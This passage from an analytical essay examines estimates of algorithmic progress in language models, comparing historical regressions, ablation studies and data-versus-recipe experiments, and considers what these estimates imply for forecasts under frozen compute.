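An influential 2022 study by Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, estimating that the advantage of a mixture of experts shrinks as models grow and that dense models would eventually overtake it. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this result to Clark and colleagues training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. That is too little data for very large models, and a mixture of experts suffers more because it needs longer training. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the amount of data along with training compute, the advantage widened. They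 also varied the size of each expert and found that many small experts usually worked better than a few large ones.

The direction of a scaling trend can therefore depend on how researchers enlarge the models.

It is unclear from theory whether the gain stays constant or grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for a mixture of experts as for a dense model when size is measured in active parameters. Adding experts would then mainly change the constants, so the gain would be roughly the same at every scale.

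Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the flat factor of 2 is too low, and that scale-dependent innovations therefore account for more of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share, measured on a log scale, from 88 to 97 percent.

That substitution is questionable for a total that ends in 2023, because the larger gains come from designs with many small experts, which researchers developed mainly from 2024 on. Older designs with fewer, larger experts probably saved less. The newer results are better evidence that a flat factor of 2 understates progress since 2023.

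## Separating better data from better algorithms

The experiments with LSTMs, Transformers and mixtures of experts compared methods on the same or similar training text. Developers also improved the text by collecting more of it, discarding poor pages and generating new text with other models. To measure what these changes contributed, researchers have to compare models trained on different data.

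### Why loss cannot compare datasets

A model's loss on text like its training data depends on how predictable that text is. A model trained on near-identical product listings would have a very low loss but would be a poor model. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, therefore reject training loss as a way to compare datasets.

Testing every model on the same held-out text helps, but it favours training data that resemble that text. A model can also improve at useful tasks while its loss on good text gets worse. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on web pages that a classifier picked out as similar to a high-quality collection. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. With some collections,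 however, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages had a higher loss on the collection itself than models trained on unfiltered pages.

Researchers therefore often use downstream tests, which measure how well a model answers questions or completes tasks. These scores are noisier than loss, and small models may do no better than chance. Mizrahi and colleagues found that models trained on most datasets scored above chance on MMLU only once they had 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of training, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so experiments with less compute have to rely on easier tests.

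A compute-equivalent gain from data also depends on the tests used to measure it. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked web pages by their similarity to sample questions from ten benchmarks and trained models on the top tenth. Compared with using every page, this cut the compute needed for a given average score by a factor of 4.7. The saving was 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy but only 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. On 39 other benchmarks, the selected pages gave worse results than pages chosen by a standard filter.

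### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Its main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to benchmark tasks. Millidge also cites the revenues of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which are around $1 billion each and apparently come mostly from AI developers.

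Millidge describes the evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and suggests a direct test: train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, using the same compute for every run.

Comparing published models cannot separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, because developers changed both at once. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as evidence of a large gain that did not depend on distillation or specially targeted data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the gap just as well.

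A commenter on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a repost of Millidge's essay, noted that Gundlach and colleagues had originally explained 6,930-fold of a 22,000-fold gain. That left a factor of about 3 (their current total of 3,360-fold leaves 6.5). The commenter warned that the remainder may not be an upper limit on the contribution of data, because both totals come from loss, while better data may show up mainly in downstream tests. One of the study's coauthors replied that it did not attribute the remainder to data or try to explain improvements in capability more broadly.

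Writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho found Millidge's case partly persuasive, especially for data generated by other models. It could also explain why capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. However, some studies that tried to exclude model-generated data still found very fast progress, so Ho was not convinced that the explanation fit the numbers.

### Crossing seven recipes with seven datasets

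Patel and Han ran an experiment close to the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger web collection filtered by a trained classifier.

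They trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, passages of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its training dataset. Loss is a sound measure here because the models being compared were trained on the same data.

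The researchers mainly tuned the learning rate. They searched for the best rate at five combinations of model size and data quantity, then fitted a formula to predict it for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used Ai2's published settings. They trained at least three models with different random seeds for each point on their scaling curves.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (range) | Gain over six years |
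|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
| Newer data | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| Both together | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | about 15 |

Patel and Han describe the 12.0-fold gain from data as 3.24 times the 3.7-fold gain from recipes. On a log scale, data supplied 1.9 times as many doublings of efficiency as recipes did, or 66 percent of the two separate gains combined. The error bars show one standard deviation, and Patel and Han think the true uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger because they tuned so few settings.

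Two results went against the trend. GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, though it had done better at smaller budgets. Patel and Han suspect noise in the tests, because GPT-NeoX had the lower loss on a dataset of educational web pages.

The Pile, which did much worse than the older OpenWebText, combines 22 sources, including computer code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers. Such text may help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Mizrahi and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their average score on ten benchmarks fell from 56.0 to 52.3 when they selected web pages that resembled code from GitHub, and to 52.6 when they selected pages that resembled papers from arXiv. Estimating the gains for both GPT-NeoX and the Pile also required extrapolating beyond the measured scores.

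Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains more text. Size made little difference in their own runs, because 10^19 FLOP, with a Chinchilla-style balance between model size and data, is enough to train on only roughly 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion.

### Are the two gains independent?

To test for interactions, Patel and Han trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They fitted a formula in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points to the score. The formula explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, so they concluded that the gains were mostly independent.

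If the compute savings from better data (a factor of 12.0) and newer recipes (3.7) were independent, they would multiply to about 44. But the measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years, or about 20 at the top of its range. If both separate gains start from the 2019 system, a laboratory that already had the 2025 data would gain only a factor of 15/12.0 = 1.25 from the newer recipes. The Shapley value would then assign data 72 percent of the joint gain on a log scale.

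Both findings can be correct. The 88 percent describes the formula's fit across all 49 combinations, while the joint gain compares only the oldest pair with the newest. The formula can fit most combinations well and still be wrong about one of those two pairs.

In a made-up grid of recipes and datasets, both improve in equal steps on a log scale, reaching separate gains of 3.7-fold and 12.0-fold, and scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. The gains overlap more as both improve, so the newest recipe and dataset together reach 15-fold instead of the 44-fold that multiplying their separate gains would give. An additive formula still explains 97 percent of the variance in this grid, so a figure of 88 percent cannot rule out a large interaction.

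Small differences in score also correspond to large differences in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added 4 points, a 44-fold gain and a 15-fold gain would be less than 2 points apart. Patel and Han trained each combination in the grid only once, so random variation could hide a gap of that size. The grid used a smaller budget than the main comparison. Adding score gains is equivalent to multiplying compute savings only if scores rise equally fast with compute for every recipe and dataset.

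### Does filtering help less at larger scale?

Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so better filtering accounts for much of the 12.0-fold gain. DataComp-LM, a public test bed for methods of selecting data, provides evidence from larger models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on its reference dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 64 percent on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model trained on open data, while using 40 percent less compute.

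The same model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. The two models were built separately and differ in more than their data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of data. Mizrahi and colleagues' results imply a gain of about 2.6-fold for DCLM-Baseline over the lightly filtered pages it came from.

Larger training runs may need looser filters. Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping the top 3 percent of tokens worked best at 10^20 FLOP, and estimated that the best share would rise to 30 percent at 10^23. They summarise the trend with this formula, where C is training compute in FLOP and F is the percentage of tokens to keep:

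F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

The runs behind this trend stopped at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the 30 percent figure is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the strictness of a different filter and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suggest the extrapolation explains the disagreement.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of no filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version, with some runs making many passes through the data, and measured average loss on three cleaner collections of text. The unfiltered sample was the worst at small training budgets, but it became the best for models with at least 330 million parameters once they were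 trained for long enough.

Large models even benefited from some text that looks useless. When Mohri and colleagues added pages of shuffled words to the training data, small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss than it did without those pages. The shuffled pages still contained information about which words tend to appear together.

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang et al., 2025) found that repeating high-quality text can work better than using a larger, loosely filtered collection when compute is limited, according to Mohri and colleagues. Earlier work suggests that the benefit of repetition starts to diminish after about four passes.

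Filtering may stop helping only at very large compute budgets. Mohri and colleagues repeated their comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion. They predict that training on the whole pool would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs, so filtering should still matter when compute is limited. Their experiments mainly measured loss rather than downstream scores and did not include mixture-of-experts models or post-training.

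Patel and Han likewise warn that their data gain may shrink in larger models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. They also expect recipes to matter more at scale than the 3.7-fold gain suggests, because mixtures of experts, FlashAttention and changes to normalization keep large runs stable or limit their memory use and training time. At their small budgets, even the oldest recipe usually worked without these changes, although their version of GPT-3's recipe was sometimes unstable on the Pile.

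### The compute behind distilled and synthetic data

Some training data take a lot of compute to make. A distilled model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher), and developers also use models to write new training text, known as synthetic data. Studies of algorithmic progress usually count only the compute used to train the final model, so they leave out the compute used to train and run the teacher.

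In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT that kept 97 percent of its capabilities. Training DistilBERT took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT, an apparent gain of about 33-fold. But DistilBERT's total rises to 103 percent of BERT's compute if BERT's own training is included.

Counting the teacher's full training compute against one student understates the gain if many students share the teacher. With ten students like DistilBERT, each would account for 10 percent of the teacher's compute, plus another 3 percent for its own training, for a gain of 7.7-fold. With a hundred students, the gain would be 25-fold. The attribution depends on how many models share the teacher and whether its developers would have trained it anyway.

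Synthetic data also require hidden compute. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, while generating text takes about 2. If the generating model has ten times as many parameters as the student, generating each token takes about 20 operations per student parameter, more than three times the compute needed to train the student on it once. Reusing the text for several students or several passes spreads this compute over more training.

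Ho also points out a limit to treating distillation as a gain in effective compute. If the most compute anyone has used to train a model is 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but it does not let a developer go well beyond them by using another 10^25 FLOP. A gain measured on small distilled models may therefore not apply at the frontier.

Synthetic data can also arguably be counted as either data or algorithms. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that AlphaGo Zero was clearly an algorithmic advance, even though it generated its own training data by playing Go against itself. Similarly, practice problems for reinforcement learning are of little use without a training method that can learn from them, so the two are complements.

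### Splitting nanochat's 600-fold fall in cost

Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2's average score on CORE, a set of 22 tests from DataComp-LM, at about 1/600 of the cost. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. By early 2026, nanochat needed eight H100 chips for three hours, which cost $73.

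The fall in cost is the product of a 224-fold drop in chip-hours, from 5,376 to 24, and a drop in the price of a chip-hour by a factor of about 2.6. But an H100 is much faster than a TPU v3, so the drop in chip-hours reflects better hardware as well as better methods and data.

Karpathy's own account, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits hardware, software, algorithms and data. Byrnes offers a rough division among the same four causes:

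| Cause | Factor | Share on a log scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 6 | 28% | Epoch AI's general trend of 30 percent more FLOP per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | A guess, consistent with Byrnes's reading of earlier studies |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5 | 14% | A guess |
| Better data | 8 | 33% | A guess |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend (1.3^7 is about 6.3), and that trend does not measure these particular chips. The data factor is 600 divided by the other three factors, so any error in them changes it. For example, if optimizations contributed a factor of 5 instead of 2.5, the data factor would fall from 8 to 4. Byrnes presents the split as a quick check that the total is plausible and did not test any of the factors.

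Byrnes's factors of 5 for algorithms and 8 for data are fairly close to the 3.7 and 12.0 that Patel and Han later measured. The match only weakly supports Byrnes's estimates, because nanochat uses newer techniques such as Muon and a different set of tests. Byrnes's factors also have to multiply to the total, whereas Patel and Han's separate gains multiply to about three times their joint gain.

A later change to nanochat gives more direct evidence about data. Blockchain News (2026), in *Karpathy's nanochat hits 2-hour GPT-2 training on 8x H100*, reported that Karpathy had cut training time from about three hours to two, mainly by replacing the FineWeb-Edu dataset with Nvidia's ClimbMix. If the new dataset accounted for the whole reduction, it made training about 1.5 times as fast. Three other datasets he tried made the results worse, including the one from DataComp-LM, the project that also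 supplied the tests.

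## Explaining why history and ablation disagree

Estimates of progress up to 2023 differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on the method. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain from published models. Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains from separate small experiments with other researchers' estimates, and could account for only a 75.8-fold gain. When they allowed some gains to grow with compute, their total rose to 3,360-fold.

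In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares two models to illustrate why the larger totals are puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3's methods and data about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

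### The arithmetic of the gap

The table shows the factors behind Gundlach and colleagues' two totals.

| Source of gain | At about 10^15 FLOP | At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 7.9, with the next row | 352 |
| Newer Transformer components | included above | 1.3 |
| Better balance of model size and data | not counted | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 2 |
| Better data | 3 | not counted |
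| Better tokenizers | 1.6 | not counted |
| Total | 75.8 | 3,360 (after rounding) |
| Gap to 22,000 | 290 | 6.5 |

The two totals do not cover the same innovations. Better data and tokenizers contribute a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 to the small-scale total but nothing to the larger one. Without them, the small-scale total is 15.8.

The 22,000-fold estimate does include better data and tokenizers. Multiplying 3,360 by 4.8 gives about 16,000 and reduces the remaining gap from 6.5-fold to 1.4-fold. If the gain from data were 12-fold, as Patel and Han measured on a different set of tests, the reconstruction would exceed the historical estimate. These calculations assume that the gains are independent, which the experiments give some reason to doubt.

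The factors of 3 and 1.6 are also rough. The first comes from a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. The second comes from a study in which an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by 68 percent. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that this figure comes from using an English-only tokenizer on multilingual text, which would make it a poor measure of historical progress. Byrnes cites a comparison in which nanochat's tokenizer and GPT-2's differed by 0 to 15 percent in how compactly they encoded text.

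The totals also cover different periods. If we extended the historical trend of 2.83-fold a year to the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues study, the gap would widen from 6.5-fold to about 28-fold.

### Each innovation's share

The shares below use a log scale. In ordinary units, the Transformer's share of the increase to 3,360 would be about 10 percent if it came first and more than 99 percent if it came last.

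| Source of gain | Factor | Share of 3,360 (log scale) | Share of 22,000 (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% | 59% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% | 13% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6 | 12% | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | – | 19% |

The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the better balance, together account for 88 percent of the reconstructed total. They account for about 72 percent of the historical total, because nearly a fifth of it remains unexplained.

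On the same scale, the 75.8-fold total from the small experiments accounts for 43 percent of the historical estimate, a larger share than the 290-fold gap suggests.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

An innovation whose gain grows with compute can make efficiency appear to improve every year, even if nobody invents anything else. Suppose its gain over an older method is:

gain = K × C^s

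Here C is the training budget of the model that uses the innovation, K is a constant, and s measures how quickly the gain grows with C. If budgets grow by a factor of h each year, the gain grows by a factor of h^s each year.

Gundlach and colleagues' series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose design stayed the same while budgets grew 4.2-fold a year, is an example. The series improved by 63 percent a year over LSTMs, which implies an s of about 0.34, since 4.2^0.34 = 1.63. Against dense Transformers, s was 0 and there was no yearly improvement.

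The 63 percent figure depends on the fitted curves. With the latest published exponents, s is about 0.39 and the yearly improvement is about 75 percent. Under either estimate, the improvement stops when budgets stop growing.

Byrnes gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times at 2025 budgets. If developers adopted it in 2018 and then only trained larger models, an analyst using the LSTM as the reference algorithm would find another 10-fold efficiency gain over those seven years. Byrnes describes this as 50 percent a year, but it is about 39 percent.

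Byrnes believes that this effect explains most of the historical estimate. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that Ho and colleagues' regression includes both time and training resources, so it should find no progress if newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute. The commenter added that time and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Byrnes replied that the procedure was not mistaken, but its result was easy to misunderstand.

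A rough calculation mostly supports the objection. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers halfway through a decade, at compute budgets of around 10^18 FLOP, and nothing else changed. The published exponents imply a gain of about 90-fold at the time of the switch. If budgets grew 4.2-fold a year, the gain would reach about 1,500-fold five years later.

Suppose an analyst fits a regression with one exponent and a steady time trend to models spread evenly over that decade, with a range of budgets in each year. The regression would estimate a total gain of about 300-fold. This overstates the gain from the switch because the regression fits a straight line to a sudden jump. However, the estimate does not include the extra gain from training larger Transformers, because it would be the same for any steady growth in budgets.

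Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed at particular dates. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, than before. The estimated rate was also slightly faster after 2018 than before it, whereas the time trend should have nearly disappeared after 2018 if later progress had come only from larger Transformers. The data were too sparse to rule out a modest slowdown, but they show no sign that other improvements stopped.

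### Possible causes and how to test them

If gains grow with compute, small experiments should find much less progress than the historical record does. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that total progress could be only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. According to Forethought, Gundlach and colleagues estimated in the first version of their paper that progress between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold with growing compute budgets, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The 21,400-fold estimate is close to the historical estimate of 22,000-fold partly because it uses the larger budgets of 2025.

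Researchers could test this explanation by training a well-tuned LSTM with 10^20 FLOP. According to the published curves, a modern Transformer would match it with about 90 times less compute. If the gain were instead close to the 29-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, that would suggest that scale explains much less of the gap.

**Data.** If better data explain much of the gap, old and new methods should perform more similarly when trained on the same text. Patel and Han's experiment gives some support to this, but it used multiple-choice questions, while the historical estimate uses loss on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank. Testing Patel and Han's models on those texts would show how much of the 12-fold gain carries over. Gains from data may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which choosing the right training examples made loss fall faster than a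 power law as the dataset grew.

Selection bias could have made the historical total too high, because developers with different methods chose different budgets. If the true yearly rate on a log scale were 1/1.23 of the estimate, the historical total would fall to 3,360. If it were 1/2.3 of the estimate, the total would fall to 75.8, leaving no gap for scale to explain. However, the bias Whitfill describes can run in either direction, so correcting it could also widen the gap. Comparing models from one developer that share a training method would help, because the estimated return to data should then move towards the experimental value.

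**Untested small innovations.** Ten independent innovations with a 1.2-fold gain each would together give a 6.2-fold gain, almost enough to close the remaining gap. One commenter on Byrnes's essay listed many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimizer and newer forms of attention. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques came after the study period, which ended in mid-2023.

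Earlier innovations could still be missing, so researchers could test more of them together in one model. Testing them separately would not be enough, because the product of the separate gains may not equal the joint gain.

Unequal tuning can distort either estimate. If researchers tuned early models badly, later methods look better in the historical record than they were. Melis and colleagues' retuned LSTM had a perplexity about 16 percent below the earlier published result. If a year of progress lowers perplexity by 10 percent, that improvement is worth about 1.6 years of progress, or nearly a 6-fold gain if progress is 3-fold a year. Retuning more of the early models would show how much of the historical trend comes from poor tuning.

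Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM has the opposite problem. Its architecture was available in 2012, but they trained it with AdamW, a newer learning-rate schedule and GPT-2's tokenizer. Their comparison leaves out any benefit LSTMs got from these changes, which the historical trend includes. But if the LSTM needs better settings at larger sizes, the comparison would overstate the Transformer's gain.

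Mixture of experts raises a similar issue. A commenter on the post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which introduces the paper, argued that comparisons underestimate the gain unless each design is trained on the amount of data that works best for it.

**Different performance measures.** The historical estimate and the ablations both use loss, but they measure it on different texts and with different tokenizers. Broader tests can give even higher rates of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for recent models, partly because its scores include improvements made after pretraining. Testing the same old and new models on every measure would separate the effect of the measure from real differences in the rate of progress.

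### Why the reconstruction is weak confirmation

The historical figure of 22,000 falls within the range of 485 to 35,860 from Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test, but so do 1,000 and 30,000. The reconstruction therefore shows that a total in the tens of thousands is possible, but gives little reason to prefer it to a much smaller one.

The two studies disagree more about individual innovations than about the total. Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at about 7- to 10-fold, which leaves at least 2,000-fold for everything else. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 352-fold to the Transformer and less than 10-fold to everything else. Even if the totals matched, at least one of these breakdowns would be wrong, unless the studies measure different things.

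Ho takes the latter view in Epoch AI's newsletter and sees no clean way to compare the scale-dependent total with earlier estimates.

### A slower rate from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han found a joint gain from better recipes and data of 1.57-fold a year, about half the historical 3-fold. Over six years, the first rate gives a total gain of 15-fold and the second gives 729-fold. They offer several reasons for the difference:

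- Some changes may help mainly in larger models or with longer passages, such as the extra normalization in OLMo-2.
- Their measure leaves out savings in inference cost, and they used the same tokenizer throughout.
- They chose a representative recipe and dataset for each year, which may not have been the best available.
- They measured performance on fairly easy tests instead of perplexity. Tests of coding or problem-solving might favour different data.

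They also did not study new sources of text, data written by experts or synthetic data.

Another likely reason is that Patel and Han's comparison leaves out the two scale-dependent changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, and find a good balance between model size and data for every recipe. Their 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes is therefore closer in scope to the gain from newer Transformer components, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.33-fold or 2.7-fold, depending on the calculation.

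The difference between the two yearly rates is also within the historical estimate's uncertainty. With updated data, that estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which just includes the 1.57-fold rate.

### What each method measures

The methods measure different things, so their results can differ even when each is accurate. The compute levels below are from the main studies of language models.

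| Method | Question it answers | Reference algorithm | Compute level | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance thresholds | How quickly does the compute needed for a fixed score fall? | First model to reach the score | Varies with the score | One unusual model can determine the rate |
| Regression on published models | How fast did overall efficiency improve? | Typical model from the starting year | Mostly 4 × 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP | Confuses better methods with developers' choices of budget |
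| Ablation | How much does a system depend on one component? | The same system with an older component | About 10^15 FLOP | Poor tuning or mismatched parts distort the gain |
| Log of successive records | What did a change add when developers adopted it? | Previous record | About 10^18 FLOP | Credit depends on the order of adoption |
| Scaling experiment | Does the gain change with compute? | Older design at several budgets | About 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, extrapolated to 10^22 | A small error in slope becomes a large error in the total |
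| Crossing recipes with datasets | How much came from methods and how much from data? | 2019 recipe and dataset | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP | Noisy test scores, and gains that appear only at larger scale |

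## Using an attribution in a forecast

Forecasters usually treat training compute and algorithmic progress as two separate sources of growth. If each year training compute grows by a factor of h and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of a, effective compute grows by a factor of h × a. At the historical rates of 4.2-fold for compute and 3-fold for algorithms, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in three years.

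This forecast assumes that a would stay the same if developers changed their compute budgets. It would not if the gains from some innovations grow with compute. Suppose the gain from existing innovations is proportional to C^s, where C is the training budget, and new innovations and better data add a factor of n each year. Then:

a = n × h^s

While h is steady, a can be steady too, so a long record of steady growth cannot show which version is right. The forecasts differ only when compute growth speeds up or slows down.

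### Freezing compute for three years

Suppose the largest training runs stay the same size for three years, so that h is 1. The last column of this table shows the fall in reducible loss from each gain, calculated with the DeepMind scaling law.

| Assumption | Yearly rate during the freeze | Gain after three years | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The historical rate continues | 3 | 27 | 40% |
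| Patel and Han's rate for 2019–2025 applies | 1.57 | 3.9 | 19% |
| All recent growth came from scaling one old invention | 1 | none | 0% |

The 27-fold forecast assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods and data at the old pace even without larger training runs. The 3.9-fold forecast does not depend on growing budgets, but it comes from small experiments, so it leaves out innovations that help only larger models. Developers whose budgets stayed at today's level could still use those innovations.

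The forecast of no gain is a lower limit because it assumes that nobody invents anything or improves the data. A less extreme forecast removes only the improvement over LSTMs that Transformers gained from growing budgets, which was 1.75-fold a year according to the published curves. Dividing the 3-fold yearly rate by 1.75 leaves about 1.7-fold a year, which would give a 5-fold gain over three years. This probably still subtracts too much, because the 3-fold rate comes from a regression that already accounts for compute.

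A freeze could also cover the compute that researchers use for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the methods, E is experimental compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E stops growing, the percentage rate of progress falls as A rises. With β set to 1 for illustration, progress that starts at 3-fold a year gives a 4.3-fold gain over three years, instead of the 27-fold gain it would give at a constant pace.

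In this model, capability growth eventually becomes proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50 percent success rate would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

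These delay estimates depend on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits progress. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth reduced capability growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. However, the main model assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute.

### Current rates that include post-training

None of the three frozen-compute cases includes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. An important part of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

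oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists figures that show how much a forecast of loss can miss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, at about 0.876 compared with 0.902, yet it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Part of o3's advantage comes from the extra compute it uses to reason before answering, so the whole difference is not a saving in training compute.

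Estimates that include post-training vary widely. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho guesses 10-fold a year (2-fold to 50-fold), based on several studies, most of which capture post-training only in part. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend. Ho found one yearly figure for post-training alone, a 3-fold rate in an Anthropic policy document, but Anthropic called it informal and gave no reasoning.

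Whitfill and colleagues estimate a rate of 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The calculation is:

growth of A = (growth of time horizon)/γ − growth of training compute

All growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1 percent rise in compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The result is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.265 a year, or about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

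The estimate depends heavily on γ. In a rough calculation with the seven-month doubling time, lowering γ from 0.454 to 0.40 raises the rate from 3.5-fold to about 5-fold a year. The evidence for γ is weak, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does.

The rate may also have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers began to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time. A rate fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 cannot include this acceleration.

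### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning.

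The statement is strong evidence that larger training runs do not explain all recent progress. If Anthropic improved its models without using much more compute, something else must have changed, such as the training data, the network design or the reinforcement learning.

It is weaker evidence about how much compute growth contributed:

- The 10^26 figure is an upper limit, not a growth rate. A developer whose training runs grew from 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have stayed below it while using 16 times as much compute.
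- "Most" models may not include the strongest. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP.
- The figure covers the compute used to train each model, not the experiments that led to it. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.
- Some new methods may work only at budgets that developers reached through earlier growth in compute.

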